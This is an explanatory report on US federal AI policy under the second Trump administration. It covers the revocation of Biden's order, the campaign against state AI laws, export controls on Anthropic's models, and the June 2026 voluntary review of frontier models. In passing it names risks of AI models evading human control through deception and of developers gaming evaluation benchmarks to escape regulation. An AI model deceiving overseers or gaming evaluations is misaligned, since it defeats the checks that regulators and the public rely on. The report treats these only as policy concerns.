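# US federal AI policy under the second Trump administration: advisers, think tanks and the durability of AI company safety commitments

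## Who makes federal AI policy, and with what instruments

US federal AI policy consists of the orders, agency decisions, contracts and agreements through which the national government deals with companies that build artificial intelligence. Congress has passed no general safety law for these companies, so most of the policy comes from the president and the agencies under him. On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump revoked the rules that Joe Biden had set for developers of the most capable models. But less than seventeen months later Trump set up a voluntary government review of such models, and in September 2026 six companies signed a safety pledge at the White House.

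The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Frontier developers are the companies that train them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). The frontier moves with every release, which makes rules hard to draft because they need a fixed cutoff. Biden based the cutoff on the amount of computation used in training, while the Trump administration defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

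### The federal actors

Presidents act mainly through executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies. An executive order cannot create powers that Congress has not given, and a later president can revoke it at once.

The best-known AI post in the White House is AI adviser to the president, whom the press calls the "czar". David Sacks, a venture capitalist, held it first, as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. The adviser has no regulatory power and works by persuading the president and having a say in what agencies do. *Executive Order No. 14365*, Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, required the heads of the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consult the adviser when they took up preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Sacks has since moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.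 Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter of June 18, 2026 described Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as carrying on the work of Sacks and of Sriram Krishnan, a second adviser who was about to leave. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, is the president's permanent science staff.

The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, has two instruments. Export controls let it require a license before a technology goes to foreigners. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models but cannot compel anyone to submit one. CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and turned it more toward the commercial potential of AI, though it kept evaluating safety, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*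 (2025). Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that Chris Fall, who became director in April 2026, resigned after three months. In autumn 2026 the center became CAISSI. Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists its tasks as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations that concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

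The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cyber agency, is responsible for classified testing. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the June 2026 order that set up the voluntary review, leaves it to the NSA's director to determine which models count as covered frontier models. It also gives the Treasury a leading role, which surprised some observers. In an analysis relayed by PPC Land (2026), Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested this was because Treasury may be one of the few departments that still has the staff after deep cuts to the federal cyber workforce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also has the trust of banks and other critical-infrastructure operators, according to Axios, and has clashed with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross over who should run the government's response.

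The Pentagon influences AI policy as a customer. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). It can also punish a supplier by designating it a supply-chain risk. This is a federal finding that the supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the supplier's use in government contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic this designation after the company insisted on limits to military use of its Claude models, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026).

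Only Congress can give these agencies new money or new powers over developers, and by the summer of 2026 it had done little of either. In June, Axios described Congress as frozen on AI ahead of the midterm elections. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June 2026 order relies on existing appropriations and that Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the cybersecurity clearinghouse it was supposed to form. Members have still drafted legislation. One bipartisan draft would create a federal framework and temporarily preempt certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

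The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026; he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force coordinates the agencies and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The people in charge of federal AI policy change quickly. Axios' June rundown of them did not include Clayton, who four months later chaired the main coordinating body.

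### Policy before 2025

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including one to test their models before release. On October 30 Biden issued Executive Order 14110, the first federal attempt to impose obligations on frontier developers.

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful across many contexts, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such risks were making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control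 through deception.

Section 4.2 directed Commerce to require companies to report three kinds of information about these models. The first was their training activities and plans, including the security measures around them. The second was who held the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) and how companies protected them. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until Commerce wrote a new definition, these requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. At full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

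Biden's order required companies to give the government information, including test results, but did not require them to get approval before releasing a model. PPC Land and others describe it more broadly, as a requirement to run safety tests before release. The reporting duty needed a basis in statute, and Biden's lawyers relied principally on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, as Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explained. NIST separately agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic on access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements provided no public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

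Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The AI Safety Institute continued after the rescission under new names.

### Seven instruments and a test of durability

Durability is the degree to which a rule or promise survives changes in government, leadership, competition or commercial interest. Four questions give a rough measure of it: who can undo the rule or promise, how fast they can do so, who checks compliance, and what consequences follow a breach. The answers differ widely across the seven instruments that the government and the companies have used or proposed.

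| Instrument | Who can undo it | How fast | Who checks compliance | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto; courts, if it is unconstitutional | Months at best, usually years | The agency or attorney general that the statute names, and the courts | Whatever the statute sets: fines, court orders, sometimes prison |
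| Agency rule | The agency, normally after public notice and comment; Congress; courts | Often a year or more, though a court can suspend a rule within weeks | The agency that issued it | The penalties in the statute behind the rule |
| Executive order | The sitting president or any successor | The same day | The White House and the agencies | For a company, nothing, unless a statute stands behind the order |
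| Contract | Either side, on the contract's terms; the government can usually end one for its own convenience | Days to months | The agency that buys | Lost revenue, damages, possible exclusion from later contracts |
| Export control | The Commerce Department or the president | Days | Commerce's export enforcement staff | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison per criminal violation, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
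| Signed pledge | Any company that signed it | At once | Whomever the signatories appoint | Reputation and the government's goodwill |
| Company policy | The company's management or board | At once | The company, and any outsiders it lets in | Reputation; a false public claim about the policy can also break consumer-protection law |

Executive Order 14110 did well on two of the four questions and badly on the other two. Commerce collected the reports, and a statute gave it the legal authority to require them. But a president could revoke the order with a signature, and Trump did. His June 2026 order states that nothing in its review section authorizes mandatory licensing, but the law firm Linklaters (2026) warns developers that he or a successor could likewise revise that assurance at any time. A company could not sue to enforce it either, since the order creates no enforceable rights.

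Export control differs from the other instruments in being both severe and easy to reverse. In June 2026 Lutnick imposed controls on Anthropic's latest models by letter, and the company took the models down. Axios judged that the letter effectively created a licensing regime. Under such de facto licensing, no law requires developers to get permission to release a model, but in practice they cannot release one without it. Few statutes have effects that severe or that rapid. But the department that imposes such a control can lift it just as quickly, so developers can infer little from it about what the rules will be a year later.

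Company promises are among the least binding instruments. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and the developer can rewrite it. The September accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is a non-binding pact between Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, built around internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump himself called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Tech leaders sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord at first had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some, including hiring an outside auditor by the end of the month. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work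 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). It is now partly clear who will check compliance, but still almost entirely unclear what happens if a company breaches the accord.

The test can understate how hard a promise is to break, because the instruments reinforce one another. Linklaters, for example, thinks developers who join the voluntary review will be better placed to win government contracts, so those that stay out could lose business. The four questions also measure only how easily something can be undone, not whether anyone wants to undo it. Commerce could probably have closed CAISI in 2025, for instance, but chose to keep it. A bill text that the House Science Committee (2026) prepared in June would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST by statute, after which abolishing it would take an act of Congress.

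### Turning points, January 2025 to December 2026

The dates up to June 2026 come mostly from PPC Land's chronology.

- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which starts the removal of Biden's other AI measures.
- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
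- February 2026: The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk; a federal judge blocks the designation in March.
- April 2026: Anthropic gives selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find thousands of unknown software flaws.
- May 21, 2026: Trump puts off signing a broader order on frontier models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.
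- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409.
- June 12, 2026: Commerce imposes export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, which go offline until July 1.
- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign the September accord at the White House.
- October 4, 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- December 3, 2026: The White House publishes the first deadlines under the accord.

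## Deregulation and the attempt to override state AI laws

Deregulation removes the federal government's own rules, while preemption stops states from enforcing theirs. Either can exist without the other, though commentators often treat them as one policy because the Trump administration has pursued both and defends both as relief for AI developers. If the federal government repeals its rules and leaves the states alone, the states become the main regulators. Congress can also preempt state law to regulate more strictly, as it did with nuclear power. Federal law sets demanding radiation-safety rules for reactors and bars states from writing their own.

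Preemption is also much harder than revoking Biden's rules, which took only Trump's signature. To override state law, he needs either an act of Congress or an agency that Congress has already given that power, and after almost two years he has neither.

### What the administration removed and what it kept

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, 2025. It was one of many Biden orders revoked by Executive Order 14148, which lists it as item (ggg) in its second section, according to the US Code note that CounselStack reproduces. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), better known as Executive Order 14179, directed officials to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a new policy of strengthening American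 "global AI dominance". It also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its guidance on how agencies use and buy AI, and the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

For frontier developers, the main change was the end of their reporting duty. Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make this reporting regular, but had not finished it when Biden left office. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the December order on state laws, later described Biden's policy as an attempt to "paralyze" the industry. That description overstates how much there was to deregulate, since Biden's order mostly asked developers for information.

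The action plan came out on July 23, 2025 under the title *Winning the AI Race*. Skadden (2025), a law firm, summarized its approach as deregulation, faster permits, government purchasing and export controls, all in the service of American dominance. But the plan kept a good deal of Biden's safety agenda:

- **Model evaluation.** CAISI was to test frontier models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to examine Chinese models too. NIST was to publish guidance so that other agencies could run evaluations of their own.
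- **Security.** The plan called for a center where companies and agencies could share information about AI-related threats, for better responses to AI incidents, and for ways to check where exported chips end up.
- **Biosecurity.** Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.
- **Standards and research.** The plan backed technical standards and a research program on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) and on keeping AI systems under control.

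The AI Action Plan did not restore the reporting duty. It told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. It called for a review of past Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations that might burden AI innovation and asked agencies to find other regulations to repeal. It also said the government should buy only language models free of "top-down ideological bias".

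So the administration still wanted to know what dangerous things models could do, but it gave up the power to make companies tell it.

The plan was also milder toward the states than what followed. It proposed that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. But it said the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

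### The moratorium and the Senate vote

Congress had already rejected a much blunter measure. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. Republicans were using a special budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but only if its provisions concern federal money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition. Under the last drafts, states that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband grants would have risked their other broadband money if they regulated AI (Bullock, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, 2025).

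Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on musicians' voices and likenesses, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz and then withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. Senators were less united than the count suggests, since Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once the deal had collapsed. Still, the vote shows that nobody could assemble a majority for overriding state laws without setting federal rules, even under a procedure that needed no Democratic votes.

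Republican leaders tried again within months. In November, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) that they were circulating new preemption language. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but the final bill did not include it. Trump signed his order on state laws days later.

### Why an executive order cannot preempt state law

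The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties above state law, but not executive orders. A federal agency's regulation can override a state law only if Congress has passed a statute giving the agency authority over the subject. Without such a statute, the president has no such authority to delegate to an agency.

Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the December order does not claim to preempt any state laws. It directs officials to look for ways to preempt them later, or to make them costly for states in the meantime. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued on constitutional grounds four days after the signing that the president cannot "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency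 Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order's effect therefore depended on what the agencies could do with their existing powers.

### What the December order achieved

**Lawsuits.** The December order told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up in a memo of January 9, 2026, which S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) obtained. The task force got its chance to act when xAI sued Colorado on April 9 over a law against "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that this was the only state AI law the order named.

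When the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24, it relied on the Equal Protection Clause. It argued that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race or sex but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument applies to few other state AI laws. The order had suggested a much broader argument, that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, but the department's complaint did not mention interstate effects, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

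Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the Colorado law on April 27, two months before it would have taken effect. Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for the delay, so the judge did not have to rule on the merits. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices and that, in EPIC's view, drops important safety and testing requirements. The case could still resume, because the order of the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days to seek an injunction after the state finishes its rules for the old law or any replacement.

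This is the closest the December order has come to a victory, and it is unclear how much credit the federal government can take. Polis, a Democrat, had criticized the original law even though he signed it, and had supported federal preemption as a way to get rid of it. The legislature had already postponed the law's start date. The lawsuit may have sped up a retreat that Colorado's own politicians wanted.

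In August 2026 the Justice Department sided with xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's views on a case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The December order had promised to spare child-safety laws, but only in its recommendations to Congress, and Bullock had warned that the promise did not bind the task force. Minnesota's ban protects adults as well as children, so the filing does not strictly break the promise, but the ban is close to the kind of law that many Republicans want to keep. By the end of November, the task force had still not won a court ruling against a state AI law.

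Commerce had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws for the task force and the grant-making agencies to use. It missed the deadline, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported six weeks later, and Broadband Breakfast's account of the federal preemption moves at the end of November includes no such list. One difficulty may have been deciding which laws to include. A leaked draft of the order had attacked both Colorado's law and California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, but the signed version left out SB 53. Bullock thought this lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from virtually certain to probable.

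The delay also held up the FCC, which was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models, but not until 90 days after Commerce had identified the offending laws. The FCC would probably lose in court anyway, because the Communications Act gives it authority over telecommunications services, not AI models. Lawrence Spiwak, a supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, called the attempt to stretch the act this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

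Bullock considered the threat to withhold broadband money the provision most likely to change what states do. Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) in 2021. More than $21 billion of it is "non-deployment" money, left over after states have paid for building networks. The December order told Commerce to deny this money to states on the "onerous" list, as far as the law allows.

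It is uncertain how far the law allows Commerce to use BEAD money as leverage over state AI policy. Congress set a formula for dividing the money and did not authorize this use. In a similar case, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled in November 2025 that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. But the BEAD program's decisions are unusually hard to challenge, because in suits brought under the BEAD statute, a court can overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that their suits do not arise under that statute, but courts apply this exception narrowly.

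A state might also give in without contesting the threat. During the moratorium debate, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry observed that small, rural, conservative states need the money, while California and New York can do without it. The threat is therefore weakest against the two states with the most important frontier AI laws.

Commerce has neither withheld the money over AI laws nor told the states clearly how they may spend it. Lutnick told senators in February 2026 that states would keep it, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026). The department's telecommunications agency postponed the guidance it owed in March, saying it needed time to review comments, as Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* reported. In September it decided to spend some of the remaining $21 billion on connecting homes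 and businesses that earlier bidding had missed, but said further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). By the end of that month senators from both parties were demanding the guidance, as Keith reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The uncertainty may itself deter governors who are considering AI bills, but it has also annoyed Republicans such as Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, whose states want the money.

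The FTC also missed its March deadline, and voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, against companies that distort a model's outputs toward undisclosed objectives, such as an ideological agenda. The FTC (2026) argues that a law like Colorado's conflicts with federal law because it appears to coerce companies into altering outputs in this way. Courts do recognize this kind of implied preemption, in which a state law gives way because it conflicts with a federal one, even though Congress never mentioned preemption.

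The weak step in the argument is the claim about what Colorado's law required. The original law prohibited only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. Bullock infers that the law could demand an untrue output only if some other valid law already did. An untrue output is also not necessarily deceptive if the company tells consumers enough about the system. Bullock found no earlier case in which the FTC had used its deception power to displace a state civil rights or consumer protection law. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, also objected on free-speech grounds that the statement would make the agency a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. When the FTC published its proposal, Colorado had already repealed the law it used as its main example, as Sequeira pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The statement was still a proposal at the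 end of November. Even a final statement could not preempt a state law by itself, though companies could cite it in court.

The White House has also applied informal pressure, calling state legislators directly and intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it dislikes, as Axios reported in April. This pressure requires no legal argument, and its effects are hard to measure. Tech Policy Press (2026) found that 29 states had enacted AI legislation by mid-2026, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025, and suggested that the federal campaign may have held some states back. It found no dramatic fall in the total number of laws. Legislative schedules could account for as many as four of the ten missing states, because the legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

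### The return to Congress

The order's remaining task was to recommend a federal law. The White House published its National Policy Framework on March 20, 2026. It is four pages long, and Axios called it more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. It covers seven areas:

1. protecting children and giving parents more control;
2. protecting communities, including from higher electricity bills caused by data centers;
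3. intellectual property and creators' rights;
4. free speech and the prevention of government censorship through AI;
5. innovation, with no new federal agency to regulate AI;
6. education and training for work with AI;
7. preemption of burdensome state AI laws.

The framework's seventh area would bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers for what others do unlawfully with their models. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. Nothing in the other six areas replaces the safety and transparency duties that states have placed on frontier developers. EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

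In June 2026 negotiators explored a deal in which Congress would pass child-safety bills in exchange for preempting state AI laws. Such a deal is appealing because voters and activists in both parties care about children's safety, and Republican preemption proposals have usually included some concession to it. Dean Ball, who had helped write the action plan, included transparency rules to protect children in his own preemption proposal. But Bullock notes that states could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child-safety laws. A broad exception for child safety would therefore leave many state AI laws in place, while a narrow one would lose the votes it was meant to win. No such deal has become law.

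On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt certain state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In mid-September, Roll Call reported that Congress still had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation (2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). Nine days later, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on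 Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*).

As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws in general. The leading bill, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate businesses that deploy AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. But those three areas are the core of state laws on frontier models. On November 19 Trahan published an explanation of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", under which a state law stands if it is more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so the next version is likely to move toward floor preemption.

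### The argument for preemption

The case that the White House and its allies make has three premises:

1. A patchwork of different state rules costs AI developers a great deal and slows innovation that the country needs.
2. AI development and use cross state lines, so they are a national matter.
3. A single national standard exists, or soon will, to take the place of the state rules.

It follows, they say, that federal law should displace state AI laws.

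Colorado's original AI law is the best evidence that a patchwork of state laws is costly. Bullock, who is skeptical of nearly every part of the December order, thinks the Colorado law was a bad one with burdensome documentation requirements, and the state's governor wanted Congress to override it. A small company that sells hiring software across the country would struggle if twenty states passed different laws of that kind. The cost is much less obvious for frontier models. Bullock describes SB 53 as a light-touch law that requires safety protocols of a sort developers already write and publish. If two states require similar documents, complying with both also costs a company little more than complying with one. The cost of a patchwork is therefore a better argument for overriding particular state laws than for a general ban on them.

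AI crosses state lines, which gives Congress the power to regulate it. Some advocates go further and argue that the Constitution already forbids many state AI laws. In September 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz based this argument on the "dormant" commerce clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that interfere with interstate trade even when Congress has not acted. The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers must house pigs, although most of the pork sold there comes from other states. Under the majority's reasoning, state laws generally survive unless they deliberately favor local businesses over out-of-state ones, and even the advocates mostly concede that the AI laws do not do this.

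They prefer an older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an even-handed law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But that case concerned an Arizona requirement to pack cantaloupes inside the state to protect the reputation of its growers, and the Court distinguished it from cases about safety. To strike down New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, under this test, a judge would have to find that the law's safety benefits are small. New York's legislature decided otherwise by a large majority, and courts are reluctant to overrule legislatures on such questions.

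These objections do not answer a political version of the point, which is that when California regulates the largest AI companies, most of which are headquartered there, people in other states live with the results but cannot vote on them. This is a reason for Congress to act, but it does little to settle what should happen while Congress does not.

The effect of preemption then depends on the national standard, which doesn't exist. The administration's own framework is only a set of recommendations, and work on the FCC standard never started. Bullock argues that "federal framework" has become a euphemism for preemption, because federal AI policy is much more popular than stopping states from making their own. If Congress overrides state laws while there are no federal rules, deregulation and preemption will together leave frontier developers with almost no AI-specific obligations. Supporters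 can reply that a temporary pause, such as the three years in the June draft, would give Congress time to write a standard. Opponents answer that the pause would also remove the industry's main reason to want a standard, since companies can currently escape the state laws only by accepting a federal one.

The FRONTIER Act responds to this objection by tying preemption to federal duties in the same three areas. The remaining dispute is whether those duties should be a floor or a ceiling. A ceiling, which forbids states to go further, gives companies the uniform rules they want but fixes protection at whatever Congress could agree on in one year, even though models change within months. A floor lets states respond faster, but companies may again face different rules in each state that goes beyond the federal minimum. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective,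 which is easy enough when a state shortens a reporting deadline but much harder when it demands a different kind of audit.

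## Voluntary review and de facto licensing of frontier models

While Congress argued over whether federal or state rules should bind AI developers, the White House was setting up a review process not based on any AI statute. Developers let the government examine their strongest models before release, and officials respond with their views. The administration calls the process voluntary, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and two White House offices persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. Since then, people have disputed whether developers still decide for themselves when to release a model.

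### Why policy changed in spring 2026

The immediate cause was a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. It finds complicated flaws in software and works out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the work of preparing a cyberattack (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic gave the model only to a group of partners, in a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair the flaws in their own software first.

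This was awkward for an administration that had spent a year removing rules. Biden's order had treated automated cyberattacks mostly as a future risk, but now a company had a model that had found thousands of real flaws. The company was also deciding on its own which businesses and agencies could start fixing them first.

Within weeks, White House staff were briefing the leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order for government review of models before release, according to a New York Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*; a White House official called the talk of an order "speculation". Some other officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve drugs before they can be sold, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously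 Shelved AI Executive Order*.

The draft that reached Trump in May was much weaker than that. It already ruled out mandatory licensing, though it gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Mitchell reported that Trump postponed the signing after phone calls from David Sacks and others. On June 2 Trump signed a version that cut this to 30 days, though some industry officials had wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the texts, found only one other notable change, a requirement that the lead agencies also consult the Commerce Secretary. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, on the forum LessWrong, a critic of the order was surprised that so little had changed and considered the result a win for the officials who worried about safety.

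### Section 3 of the June 2026 order, step by step

The order's third section, as the Federal Register printed it, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the review. It works like this:

1. **Benchmark.** The agencies develop a classified set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The tests do not cover biological or chemical weapons, as Biden's order did.
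2. **Threshold.** The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see them.
3. **Determination.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building passes the threshold.
4. **Early access.** If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
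5. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together select who gets the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days in the fourth step end when the first outside partners receive the model, though press accounts usually describe the step as 30 days before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have exclusive access, so a developer following the process as written could still wait much longer than a month to release the model publicly.

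The order also doesn't specify what happens after a bad result. It doesn't define an acceptable level of risk or give any agency the power to stop a release. It doesn't guarantee that a developer who cooperates can release the model without trouble either, and the lack of a guarantee mattered within ten days.

Section 3 ends with the clause disclaiming any mandatory license, but the administration gave up very little by including it. As Just Security pointed out, the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and the order invokes none. The clause also covers only section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Commerce could therefore use export law against a model without contradicting the order.

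People who disagreed about regulation agreed that the order laid the groundwork for a mandatory system. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights praised the order for creating something such a system would need to work, a government test of whether a model has become dangerous, and thought this a sturdier foundation than Biden's order. The LessWrong critic opposed the order for preparing the infrastructure for licensing. The comparison with Biden's order is partly fair, because its computation cutoff was easy to check but only loosely related to whether a model can, for example, hack into a bank. However, nobody can run a capability test until there is a model to test.

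The 60 days ran out on August 1. Three days later, White House staff went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, but did not plan to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), companies outside the meetings did not know what it contained, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. The unknowns listed in Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) included which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

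There is a decent argument for classifying the tests. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that developers might try to "game" benchmarks to escape regulation, and a published list of hacking tests would make that easier. It could also give attackers ideas. Neither reason justifies classifying the procedure, including how long a review takes, who signs off on it, and what a company can do if it disagrees.

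### CAISI's agreements and its independence

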